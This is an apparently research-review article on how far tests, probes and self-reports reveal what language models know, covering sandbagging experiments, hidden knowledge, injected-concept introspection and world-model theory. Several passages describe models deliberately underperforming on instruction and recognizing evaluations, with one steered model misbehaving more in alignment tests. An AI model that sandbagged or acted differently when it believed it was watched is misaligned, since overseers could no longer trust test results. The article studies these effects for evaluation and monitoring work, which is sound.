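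Another instruction told the models to choose the option least likely to be correct. Qwen's average accuracy across subjects then fell to about 6% and Phi's to 5%, while Llama's stayed above 10%. Cacioli takes this as proof that Qwen and Phi can avoid right answers when the instruction is specific enough. The scores show that the two models had some information about the answers, but perhaps not much. With ten options, a model can score 0% without knowing any of the right answers, by choosing an obviously absurd option every time. Reliably identifying one wrong option out of ten removes only log₂(10/9) = 0.15 of the 3.32 bits of uncertainty about which is right. With two options, it would remove all the uncertainty, because the other option must be right.

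In the first experiment, the options were always in the same order, so Llama's preference for E and F might have come from the content of those options. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) therefore rotated the options of each of the 2,000 questions by a random number of places. Llama was again the only model that clearly followed the instruction, and its accuracy with the options in their original order fell from 38.0% to 21.7%. It chose E for 51.2% of the questions in the original order and 49.9% after the rotation, although the text at E had changed for every question.

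The next table gives the results after rotation for the three positions that Llama chose most often.

| Position | Share of all answers | Share of answers when the right option was there |
|---|---|---|
| E | 49.9% | 72.1% |
| F | 17.5% | 33.3% |
| G | 12.8% | 34.0% |

The second column is higher than the first in every row. The columns would match if only the position had mattered, and the second would be lower if Llama had been avoiding right answers. Llama's choices therefore still contained information about the right answers, and it leaned toward them. Cacioli had planned a stricter test of the position explanation, which required Llama to choose the same letter before and after the rotation on more than half of the questions. It did so on only 37.3%, so the test was inconclusive.

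Checking only for below-chance scores would have missed Llama's change in behavior, which was obvious from the distribution of its answer letters. However, only one model showed the pattern, under one instruction, and nobody knows how often ordinary prompts produce something similar. Cacioli also warns that more capable models may do badly in ways that leave no such trace. A normal spread of letters, like a chance score from a suspect, is therefore weak evidence of an honest attempt.

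### Words that models recognize but cannot produce

A model can also do better on a multiple-choice test than its other answers would suggest. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, gave six models 2,406 definitions, 1,503 in English and 903 in Chinese, and asked for the word each described. The models had 21 attempts at each definition, and failed all 21 on 15–29% of the English definitions and 57–72% of the Chinese ones.

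They then had to choose the same words from four options. The researchers repeated each question with the right answer in each of the four positions, and a model had to be right at least three times. A model that always chose the same position would be right only once. In English, the failures that models recognized outnumbered those they did not by 11.2 to 1, and in Chinese by 4.9 to 1. (These counts leave out the ambiguous cases, where a model was right twice.)

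One definition described the belief that countries should manage their international relations without seeking input or collaboration from others. Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" all 21 times, but when given four options, it picked "unilateralism" whatever order they were in.

Choosing the right word doesn't prove that the model had stored a link between the definition and the word, because a good definition can be enough to work out which option fits best. To test this, Xia and colleagues replaced the right answer with a decoy, a wrong word that fitted the definition fairly well. Models chose the decoy, which they could not have recognized as the answer, in 27.6% to 41.2% of cases, depending on the model and language. When the right word was available, they chose it 48 to 61 percentage points more often than they had chosen the decoy. That difference may still overstate what they had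 stored, because the right word also fits the definition better than the decoy does.

A hazard test has the same weakness. If one option describes a cyclist about to turn into the car's path and the other three describe things that rarely happen on roads, a model could choose correctly without having noticed the cyclist.

Harder tests reduced the gap. When all three wrong options were close in meaning to the definition, recognized failures outnumbered unrecognized ones by 5.7 to 1 in English and 3.2 to 1 in Chinese. For the four models that also had to define the word correctly, the ratios were 3.9 and 1.7. Under the strictest count, the English ratio was still 1.7, but the Chinese ratio fell to 0.65, so most Chinese failures no longer counted as recognized.

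### Giving the first letter

Xia and colleagues' better test gives the model no answer options. After a model had failed 21 times, they told it the first letter of the word, or the first character in Chinese, and gave it 20 more attempts.

Some words would have appeared in those attempts even without a letter. A model that produces a word 5% of the time has a 34% chance of missing it in 21 attempts and a 64% chance of producing it at least once in the next 20. The researchers therefore gave the models another 20 attempts without a letter. The table shows how often the right word appeared.

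| Hint | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

Giving the correct first letter raised the rate of producing the word by 50 percentage points in English and 30 in Chinese, while giving a wrong one lowered it. When Qwen2.5-72B was told that the word began with "u", it produced "unilateralism" in all 20 attempts.

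Some definitions might fit several words, in which case the letter would only tell the model which one the researchers wanted. Three people checked the English failures. They agreed less often with the automatic judgment that a definition had a single answer than with the other automatic judgments. But on the 330 failures where at least two of them confirmed a single answer, the increase was still 50.5 points.

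Xia and colleagues could not tell how the letter helps. It may help the model retrieve a word it had already linked to the definition, or the model may search among words that begin with that letter until it finds one that fits, as people do with crosswords. Searching would also explain why a wrong letter hurts performance, because the right word is no longer among the candidates. It would explain, too, why models almost never produced invented words when given their first letters (0 of 1,600 cases in English and 1 of 1,596 in Chinese), since the prompt asked for a real word.

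The best evidence against the search explanation comes from comparing the right word with other real words that fitted the definition equally well. In English, models given a first letter still produced the right word 29 percentage points more often than the alternative. But this comparison used only 44 definitions, and models showed no such preference in Chinese. A search might also find a familiar word more easily. To settle the question, researchers would have to look inside the model and see whether it represented the word before it received the letter.

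Both explanations require the model to have stored the word and something about its meaning. They differ on whether the definition had already activated the model's representation of the word when the model failed to produce it. The effect may be limited to vocabulary. In a test on 300 other facts, the same kind of hint recovered only 2.0% of the answers.

Before each attempt, a model rated from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it could pick the word from four options. These ratings did not distinguish the words it went on to produce from those it missed. The researchers did better with signals they calculated from the models, such as how much a model's answers varied over 20 attempts. These signals had AUCs from 0.52 to 0.84, where 0.5 is chance. None of the signals reliably showed whether the model would recognize a word it had failed to produce.

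Models could also say that a word was on the tip of their tongue. They said this about as often for words they later failed to recognize as for those they recognized (odds ratio 1.06, 95% interval 0.75 to 1.50), so the reports carried no detectable information about which words a model would recognize. The number of reports seemed to depend mostly on the model. In English, Gemma-3-27B made 4 and Mistral-7B made 1,468, whereas the number of words a model failed to produce but later recognized varied only from 132 to 521 across 14 models.

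### Facts inside a model and facts in its answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked inside three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used about 1,700 questions on subjects such as who wrote a book or which company made a product, and collected 1,000 answers from each model to each question. They then paired every right answer with every wrong one and calculated

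K = (pairs in which the right answer has the higher score) / (all pairs).

K is the fraction of questions a model would get right on a two-option test if it always chose the answer with the higher score. The scores can come from outside the model, such as the probability that it will give each answer, or from inside it. To get the inside scores, the researchers trained a probe on other questions to judge from the model's internal activity whether an answer was right.

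One question was which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 was far more likely to answer "BMW" than "Volvo". There were two right answers and four wrong ones, which gives eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of giving them put the right answer first in 3 of the 8 pairs. When the researchers instead asked the model whether each answer was true and ranked the answers by the probability of "True", 5 of the 8 pairs were correct. The probe ranked all eight correctly.

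For every model and type of question, K was higher with the probe than with any of the outside scores. It was 40% higher on average, equivalent to a rise from 0.50 to 0.70. The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, largely because asking Llama whether an answer was true revealed much of what the probe found. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never gave it in 1,000 attempts.

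Gekhman and colleagues call this hidden knowledge. As with Alpamayo, though, the probe alone does not show that the model uses the information. The comparison also covers only three outside scores, and another way of asking might have drawn out more knowledge.

A newer study, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), suggests that it often would. It tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia without looking inside the models. It counted a fact as stored if a model could usually supply it when shown the Wikipedia text that leads up to it, and as known only if the model could usually answer four separate questions about it, two of which asked for the fact in reverse. For example, a model might be able to name the Boardwalk club as the venue of Oasis's first gig but be unable to say which band played its first gig there.

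By these standards, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% without step-by-step reasoning and 11–12% even with it. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those they had not stored. This supports the idea that reasoning mostly helps models find facts they already have, although a model that has stored fewer related facts would also have less to reason from.

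The size of the gap depends partly on the definitions. A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds on either of two tasks, but as known only if it passes all four questions. If a model passed each question 93% of the time and its failures were independent, it would fail at least one question for 25% of the facts. Real failures probably cluster on the same facts, which would make this effect smaller. The Wikipedia text may also help a model infer a fact it has not stored, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess.

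Calderon and colleagues also found that most models did worse on reverse questions when they had to produce the answer, but not when they could choose it from a list. They conclude that the models have learned the fact in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one. The decoys in Xia and colleagues' study are a reason for caution, because a model may work out which option fits without having stored the fact in that direction.

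Calderon and colleagues suggest that what looks like hidden knowledge may be knowledge that a model can express only in the right context. Their results make this plausible but don't test it directly, because their study and that of Gekhman and colleagues used different models and facts. A direct test would take the answers that Gekhman and colleagues' probe ranked first but the model never gave, and show the model the kind of text in which it probably learned them. If it then gave the right answers, that would show it could express the knowledge, but not when given the original question alone.

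## Language models asked about states that researchers planted or can read

Researchers can create an internal state in a language model and then ask the model about it. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, points out that experimenters cannot do this with people. They can change what a person sees or hears, but they have to infer the resulting state. When a patient with blindsight says he saw nothing, for example, nobody has an independent record of his experience to compare with his answer.

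### Planting a concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes experiments carried out at Anthropic in 2025 on its Claude models. To find the pattern of activity for a word such as "dust", Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about dust" and recorded its activity just before it answered. Subtracting the average activity for other words left a pattern v that was specific to dust. Lindsey then steered the model with this pattern, replacing its activity h at one layer with

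h + s·v,

where s sets the strength. The model meanwhile read a prompt explaining that researchers might inject a thought, and asking whether it detected one. In sham trials, it read the same prompt but Lindsey added nothing.

A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought and named the thought correctly. The model also had to report the thought before mentioning the injected word, because a model that had already written "dust" for no reason could notice the oddity by reading its own answer.

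Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 sham trials, which leaves d′ undefined, but their underlying false-alarm rate could be as high as 3%. At that rate, Opus 4.1 would have a d′ of about 1.0 and a c of 1.4, and a lower rate would raise both. It distinguished the two kinds of trial to some extent but was strongly biased against reporting a thought. The 20% slightly overstates its performance because Lindsey chose the best layer and strength after seeing the results, but it also leaves out trials where the model noticed something and named it wrongly.

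When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", the model answered "yes" 20% of the time without an injection and 42% of the time with one. d′, which measures how well the answers distinguished the two conditions, was only 0.64, and just two of the 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept.

Lindsey tested whether injections make the model more likely to say "yes" in general. They did not make it say "yes" more often to unrelated questions that it normally answers "no". An injected concept might also make the model more likely to talk about that concept, and claiming to detect a thought would give it an opportunity to do so. Lindsey therefore told the model that if it detected nothing, it should talk about any concept it chose. It still reported an injected thought in 18% of 50 trials.

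Asking "What are you thinking about?" would be a weaker test than asking whether an injected thought is present. If an injection makes the word "love" more likely, a model that begins its answer "I am thinking about" may finish it correctly without having registered anything about its own state. To report that a thought is present, the model needs a further state that depends on the injected one. Lindsey counts such reports as indirect evidence that this further state exists, and accepts that the mechanism could be shallow.

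In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's answer and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually said the word was an accident. When Lindsey also added the pattern for bread to the model's earlier activity, the model accepted the word as intended. The model evidently used its earlier activity to judge whether it had meant to say "bread".

### Detecting a state but misnaming it

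A model can correctly detect that researchers planted a concept in it but misidentify the concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested a Qwen and a Llama model. They gave no false alarms in 30 and 50 sham trials, respectively. Both often detected a real injection but named the wrong concept, and apples were a common guess.

A model may also be able to identify an injected concept but tend not to report the injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) separates identification from reporting by supplying the start of the model's answer, so that the model only has to name the concept. Models reported 242 of the study's 500 concepts at least 32% of the time and the other 258 less often. A linear model based on the concepts' patterns explained 44% of the variation in detection. An average detection rate is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would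 detect any particular state, such as a representation of danger.

Some researchers suspect that models only detect anomalies. Singh and others, whom Ferrara cites, found that models can't reliably tell a change in their internal activity from a change in their input. Lindsey has some evidence against the strongest version of this view. When the pattern for a word was added to the activity for an unrelated sentence, models could often report the word and still copy the sentence correctly.

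### Detections that the answers hide

A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the software usually picks a word at random according to those probabilities. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) examined the probabilities directly. They planted a concept in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, and stopped planting it before they asked the model about it. The text of that exchange was the same with or without the concept, so the model could not infer the answer from the text.

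When researchers simply asked whether anyone had injected a concept, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. If they only counted answers, they would need about 39,000 per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

The result changed when the prompt included a document that explained how a model might access its earlier states and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" was then 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% otherwise. If we treat these probabilities as hit and false-alarm rates, d′ rose from 0.13 to 2.15 and c fell from 2.81 to 1.33. A lower criterion alone would have raised the hit rate only to about 1.1%. The document therefore seems to have made the model's answers more sensitive to injections, whereas system prompts mostly change how readily models refuse. The exact values of d′ and c are uncertain because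 they depend on the tails of the bell curves, which are the least reliable part.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also converted the activity at each layer into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. The effect of an injection was strongest around layers 58 to 62 of 64, where the probability of "yes" approached 100%, before the last two or three layers weakened it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* reports a similar pattern, with the odds of "yes" in the middle layers often 10 to 1,000 times as high as in sham trials.

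The contrast resembles the one between yes/no and forced-choice tests. A model that answers "no" in both conditions is like an observer with a very strict criterion for saying "yes". The criterion no longer matters if an experimenter compares an injection trial with a sham trial and picks the one where "yes" was more probable. In a blindsight test the patient makes that comparison, but here the experimenter makes it, using probabilities that never appear in the model's answers. The comparison shows that information about the injection affected the processing behind the answer, but not that the model could use that information to make a choice.

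The researchers came closer to a true forced choice by asking the model which of nine concepts they had planted. With the best of 24 prompts, the model's choices, as read from layer 62, carried 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the planted concept. The model identified programming 99.9% of the time but never identified cats or bread. These figures overstate what its actual answers would reveal, because the information declined between layer 62 and the output.

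Part of the effect may be a loss of certainty. Injections hardly affected answers to simple factual questions, but they shifted answers to confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. With some prompts, they shifted those answers more than the answer to the question about injections. But uncertainty alone would not let the model identify the injected concept. The helpful document had the opposite effect on Llama-3.3-70B, lowering its accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Because chance is 50%, its answers still carried information about the injection, but they were wrong more often than right.

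### Eight models that report no change

Ferrara tested eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. While a model processed an ordinary test question, Ferrara altered its activity at layer 16 and asked the model whether its computation had changed. In other trials, Ferrara altered nothing or applied a random disturbance. As a further control, Ferrara gave an unaltered copy of the model only the visible text, to measure how much a reader could guess from the text alone.

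Over 508 pairs of real and sham trials, the pooled d′ was 0.00 (95% interval −0.041 to 0.043). A larger set of 11,216 pairs, from two of the models, gave a d′ of 0.0039. Its interval just excludes zero, but the effect is far too small to matter. The result also depends on Ferrara's choice to drop unreadable answers. Counting them as no evidence of a change gives −0.12.

The information was present in the models' activity. A probe distinguished real from sham trials with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% in Mistral-7B, and made no errors on its test cases at the later layers Ferrara checked. When Ferrara trained a version of Qwen to report such changes, it was right in all 100 real and all 100 sham trials. (Its d′ of 5.15 is simply the highest value possible with that many trials, if 99.5% and 0.5% stand in for 100% and 0%.)

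The untrained Qwen2.5-7B answered that nothing had changed in essentially every trial. By convention, this gives a d′ of zero whether a model fails to detect changes or detects them without reporting them. Qwen also stated lower confidence in its answer after a real change. Given one trial with a real change and one without, picking the less confident trial would identify the real change 64.7% of the time, equivalent to a d′ of 0.53. Stated confidence was therefore informative here, although it had not been for words that models failed to produce.

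The study contradicts Lindsey's less directly than it may seem to. Ferrara's changes did not stand for any particular concept, and even Opus 4.1 noticed random patterns in only 9 of 100 trials, at a higher strength than most concepts needed. Ferrara's models were also fairly small, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that the wording of the question can almost completely hide an ability.

### Injected pain

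In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (November 2026), Ferrara planted a state that should be easier to describe. Other researchers had found a pattern of activity that distinguishes descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other bodily sensations. Ferrara added this pattern to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B while the models read and answered neutral questions. The models then had to say whether they had experienced pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional content, or nothing.

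The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-32B.

| Measure | Result with the pain pattern |
|---|---|
| Reports that name pain | 0 of 1,440 |
| Accuracy of a probe at telling pain from sadness | Almost 100% |
| Accuracy of emotion reports after training the model to give them | 100% |
| Choosing to delete a user's photographs instead of turning on a lamp | 80% (29% with the sadness pattern) |

The smaller models also almost never named pain. Llama named it in 4 of 120 trials at the highest strength, but also in 3 of the same 120 when it was given only the text of its altered answers. Its few correct reports are therefore almost no evidence that it had access to the state itself.

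In these trials, the pattern was no longer active while the models wrote their reports, so Ferrara also ran trials that kept it active throughout. At about the strength the original researchers had used, models named pain in at most 1.9% of reports. At a higher strength, Llama named pain in 37.8% of its reports, but also in 38.3% of its judgments of a neutral passage written by someone else. The pattern was affecting what Llama wrote about emotion in general, so its reports were not good evidence that it had noticed its own state.

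When Ferrara made the two smaller models choose between two labels, neither of which was "nothing", their choices did not move toward pain. Adding the patterns at an earlier layer shifted choices toward sadness, joy and some concrete topics, but not toward pain. This is evidence against the explanation that the models had a strict criterion for reporting a state and, because they could always answer "nothing", did so when the criterion wasn't met.

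The pattern may not represent pain as people understand it. Llama completed a sentence beginning "I feel:" 160 times and never used words for physical pain, but most of the completions written under the pain pattern at moderate strength contained words such as "guilty" or "worthless". An unaltered model that read Qwen2.5-32B's answers under the pattern judged them sad more often than pained. A wrong label would not explain why Qwen2.5-32B said in all 17,640 of its reports that nothing had changed.

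### Information that a model uses

The probes in these studies show that information about the planted state was available. Like the probe of Alpamayo, they do not show by themselves that the model used it. Any strong pattern added to a model's activity is likely to leave a trace that a probe can find. Training a model to report a state does not show that it used the information before the training, because the training may create the connection. Ferrara's trained reporters also generalized poorly, and were right only 0% to 6% of the time on planted states outside their training.

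The choice about the photographs is better evidence of use. Qwen2.5-32B deleted them far more often under the pain pattern than under a sadness pattern of the same size, so the effect did not come just from disturbing the model. Steering along the harmfulness direction passed a similar test. But steering can push a model into states it never enters on its own. Lindsey found that at high strengths, Claude became consumed by the planted concept and eventually wrote garbled text.

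To find out whether a model uses a naturally occurring state, researchers can remove it. If they suspect one direction represents a cyclist in the road, they can subtract the activity along that direction in a scene with a cyclist and see whether the model still brakes. They can also run the model on the same scene with and without the cyclist, copy the relevant activity from one run into the other, and see whether the decision changes. These tests can still miss a state the model uses, because other parts of a model sometimes compensate when researchers disable one.

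Results from planted states may not carry over to natural ones, which arise through the model's usual processing and fit the conversation. A model that fails to report a planted state might still report a natural one. If it does report a planted state, it may have detected only that its activity was unusual, so it could still miss a naturally occurring representation of danger, which need not be unusual.

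Self-reports can be useful even if a model has no access to its internal states. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a system in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation after it responds. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, with a false-alarm rate of 1% (d′ = 3.1 relative to the classifier's labels). Claude can find the evidence of harm by rereading the conversation, so the result shows that it can recognize a hazard when asked, but not that it represented the hazard while writing its response.

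### Recognizing a test

One natural state, a model's recognition that it is being tested, directly affects the value of behavioral tests. In 2025, Joe Needham and others gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83 (corresponding to a d′ of 1.35), compared with 0.92 for people.

Models' unprompted remarks are a less complete measure, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Their readings of its internal activity indicated that in some cases it believed it was being tested but did not say so. A direct question does not depend on what the model volunteers, but it can suggest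 the idea of a test, so researchers also need to ask the same question about real conversations, as Needham and others did.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the conversations it believes are real and in none of those it believes are tests. With a d′ of 1.35 and a neutral criterion, it will recognize 75% of tests and mistake 25% of real conversations for tests. It will then misbehave in 2.5% of tests and 7.5% of real conversations, so the tests will understate the real rate by a factor of three. Running more tests of the same kind will make the estimate more precise but won't correct this error.

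A model's ability to recognize tests also makes it harder to tell whether it perceives hazards. If obviously dangerous requests are common in tests and rare in real use, a model may refuse them partly because they look like tests. Researchers could separate this effect from the effect of the danger itself by making dangerous requests look like ordinary use and harmless ones look like tests.

Researchers can also intervene on a model's recognition that it is being tested. Neel Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* names Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influential example. In alignment tests, that model sometimes volunteered that it thought it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers used steering to suppress the related internal representations, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. This is evidence that those representations had contributed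 to its good behavior. But they might also help the model notice suspicious requests, so suppressing them could make it worse at recognizing danger. Checking whether the steered model can still identify harmful requests would help distinguish these explanations.

### Translating activity into text

The tool that revealed Opus 4.6's unspoken recognition consists of two copies of the model. The first turns a pattern of internal activity into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activity from that description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the copies together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible, which favors descriptions that contain information about the activity. Researchers do not have to decide in advance what to look for, as they do with a probe.

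The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, though the researchers found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. A description can contain false statements and still help with the reconstruction. The first copy is also a capable language model, so it could infer from traces of the prompt that the situation looks like a test, even if the original model had not. The researchers therefore checked their findings about Opus 4.6 with other methods, including changes to the prompt. As with a probe, only an intervention can show that the model uses what the text describes.

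Demand for such tools is growing because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic already runs some monitors that use tools for translating a model's internal activity into text, but in December 2026 it judged them not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

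## What choices can and cannot determine about a system's inner model

Researchers cannot measure or alter the internal states of a wild animal, or of a chatbot whose developer keeps its workings private, so they have to rely on behavior. In 1956 Edward Moore proved that no experiment on a sealed machine can distinguish two internal designs that always behave alike. In 2025 a team at Google DeepMind proved that the choices of a sufficiently competent agent reveal how its environment works. These results are compatible because a system's choices can reveal facts about the world without revealing how the system stores them.

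### Two alarms with different states

Moore studied machines with a finite number of internal states. At each step the machine receives an input and moves to a state that depends on the input and its previous state. Its output depends on its current state. The experimenter chooses the inputs and observes the outputs but can't open the machine.

Suppose two roadside alarms each receive one of three inputs every second: a child, a dog or an empty road. Alarm A has two states and Alarm B has three. Both start in "Clear".

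| Latest input | Alarm A | Alarm B |
|---|---|---|
| Child | "Hazard" (sounds) | "Child" (sounds) |
| Dog | "Hazard" (sounds) | "Dog" (sounds) |
| Empty road | "Clear" (silent) | "Clear" (silent) |

After any sequence of inputs, either both alarms are in "Clear", or A is in "Hazard" while B is in "Child" or "Dog". Their outputs match in every case, so they are behaviorally equivalent and no experiment can tell them apart. Merging "Child" and "Dog", which no experiment can distinguish, turns B into A. Moore showed that experiments can at most identify the smallest equivalent machine, which here is A.

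Alarm B may represent the difference between children and dogs even though it does not use it, because the two alarms are equivalent only for these inputs and outputs. If an engineer added a lamp that lit up in the "Child" state, B would respond differently to children and dogs, while A would have no such state to connect the lamp to. Asking a system a second question can have the same effect as adding the lamp.

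Identifying even the smallest machine requires a known limit on the number of states. An alarm might behave exactly like A for the first 1,000 children and then stay silent forever, and an experimenter who stopped at 1,000 could not tell it from A. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Automata, experiments with*, no algorithm can identify every machine of a closely related kind when the number of states is unknown, though many can be identified.

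When the limit on the number of states is known, a finite test is enough. If two machines with n and m states ever behave differently, some sequence of at most n + m − 2 inputs will reveal it. This follows from grouping the states of both machines by their output, then splitting the groups by the outputs the states lead to one input later, two inputs later and so on. There are at least two groups at the start, each round that splits a group adds at least one, and there can be at most n + m groups. Alarms A and B have five states between them, so three inputs suffice, and an experimenter could try all 27 possible sequences. An alarm with 20 bits of memory can have about a million states, and a faulty copy of it might behave correctly for two million inputs before the fault showed.

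### The dispute over mental images

Psychologists faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they argued about how people store what they imagine. Stephen Kosslyn and others thought mental images are laid out somewhat like pictures, while Zenon Pylyshyn and others thought they are more like descriptions, such as "the tower is left of the gate".

Much of the evidence came from response times. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people drawings of two objects and asked whether they had the same shape. When the shapes matched, the time people took to answer rose linearly with the angle between the objects, by roughly one second for every 60 degrees. It looked as if people were turning a picture in their heads.

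John Anderson argued in 1978 that such results could not settle the question, because a theory makes predictions only when it combines a representation with processes that operate on it. Suppose the picture theory stores a picture I and applies a process T. Let f translate any picture into a description without losing information, and let f⁻¹ translate it back. The description theory can then store f(I) and apply

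T* = f ∘ T ∘ f⁻¹,

which means translating the description into a picture, applying T and translating the result back. This gives f(T(I)), a description of exactly the picture that the other theory produces, so both theories predict the same answer. Anderson thought that a description theory could match the response times too. Short of decisive physiological evidence, he concluded, psychologists would have to choose between the theories on grounds such as simplicity and efficiency.

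The same construction works in a neural network. Suppose a layer has activity h, and the next layer multiplies it by weights W. If we replace h with Rh, where R is any invertible matrix, and W with WR⁻¹, the next layer still receives

(WR⁻¹)(Rh) = Wh.

Every output stays the same, although the activity in the first layer has changed.

Pylyshyn and Frederick Hayes-Roth replied in 1979. Pylyshyn objected that Anderson's substitute theory gets its predictions by imitating the theory it is supposed to replace. He also distinguished models that give the same answers from models that go through the same steps, and thought response times across many tasks could be evidence about the steps. Hayes-Roth objected that the theories psychologists actually propose can be distinguishable even if some imitation exists. Once a theory specifies its processes and how long they take, it can make predictions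 that its rivals do not.

Mental rotation shows why these replies are strong. A computer that stores an object as a list of coordinates can rotate it by any angle in one calculation, so a simple description theory predicts that the angle won't affect how long rotation takes. The theory can match the data by assuming that the mind rotates the object one degree at a time, at a sixtieth of a second per degree, but then it needs to explain why. The picture theory needs an explanation too, since a picture doesn't inherently have to turn gradually.

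Pylyshyn proposed that people know real objects take time to turn, and imitate this when asked to imagine turning one. Kosslyn and others had found that people take longer to scan between places that are farther apart on a memorized map. Pylyshyn tested his idea by having people imagine a map and give the compass bearing from one place to another, and distance no longer affected their response times. The effect of distance therefore seems to depend on the task and not only on a fixed format.

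Brain data provided evidence that response times could not. In 1995 Kosslyn and others reported that imagining objects of different sizes activated different parts of the primary visual cortex, which is laid out like a map of the visual field. In 1999 they disrupted this area with magnetic pulses and found that people became slower at comparing imagined stripes as well as visible ones, which suggests that the activity was not just a by-product of imagining. However, some people with extensive damage to the area can still form mental images. Pylyshyn also objected that a pattern can be laid out like a picture in the brain without working as a picture in thought.

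### Recovering a world model from choices

Moore and Anderson were concerned with a system's internal states. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead asked what a system must have learned about its surroundings to behave as well as it does. In *General agents contain world models*, they proved that an agent competent at enough multi-step goals must have learned an accurate world model. Here, a world model is an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

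The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, each of which the agent can reach from any other. The probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent can see the whole state, has at least two actions, and always does the same thing given the same history and goal. It must also be competent, meaning that for every goal with up to n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.1, an agent must succeed at least 72% of the time where the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's internal workings or training.

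The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose the agent drives a simulated car, and braking hard at a certain wet spot stops the car before the crossing 70% of the time. The experimenter gives the agent a choice between two goals, each of which requires it to brake hard at that spot ten times:

- turn left first, then stop before the crossing on at most r of the ten attempts;
- turn right first, then stop before the crossing on more than r of them.

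The agent has to brake hard every time, so it can't fail on purpose and can only pick the likelier goal with its first turn. The chance of at most 6 successes is 35%, and the chance of at most 7 is 62%. The best agent therefore turns right when r is 6 or lower and left when r is 7 or higher. From the switch at 7 out of 10, the experimenter can infer that the probability is about 0.7, although the agent never stated a probability.

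A less competent agent may switch somewhat too early or too late. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ obtained in this way satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

When δ is small and n is large, the error is the sum of a term proportional to δ/√n and a term proportional to 1/n. For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the bound on the error is 0.23 when n = 10, 0.10 when n = 50 and 0.02 when n = 1,000. Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if it meets the competence condition for long enough goals.

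The bound is much less informative about rare events. If P = 0.01, n = 50 and δ = 0.1, the error can be as large as 0.02, twice the probability itself, so an agent could meet the competence condition while treating that event as impossible. Reducing the bound to half the probability would take goals of about 880 steps. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent may not need to learn some unlikely transitions. Many hazards are unlikely transitions, so general competence is weak evidence that an agent has learned about any particular one.

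The result also does not hold for agents with only immediate goals. To get the best outcome at the next step, an agent only has to identify the action most likely to succeed, not how likely it is to succeed. An agent that brakes instead of swerving could make the same choice whether braking works 90% of the time and swerving 80%, or braking works 2% of the time and swerving 1%. Richens and colleagues prove that no method can derive any informative bounds on these probabilities from such an agent's choices. The same limit applies to an alarm that reacts only to the current scene, so its warnings cannot show that it has a model of what happens next.

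Real agents may not meet the competence condition for every goal. Richens and colleagues therefore tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All of their trained agents failed completely at some goals, but the average error in the recovered model still fell in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random. For these agents δ must be below ½, because an agent that chose by tossing a coin would always have at least half the best agent's chance of achieving an either-or goal, even though its choices would reveal nothing about any inner model.

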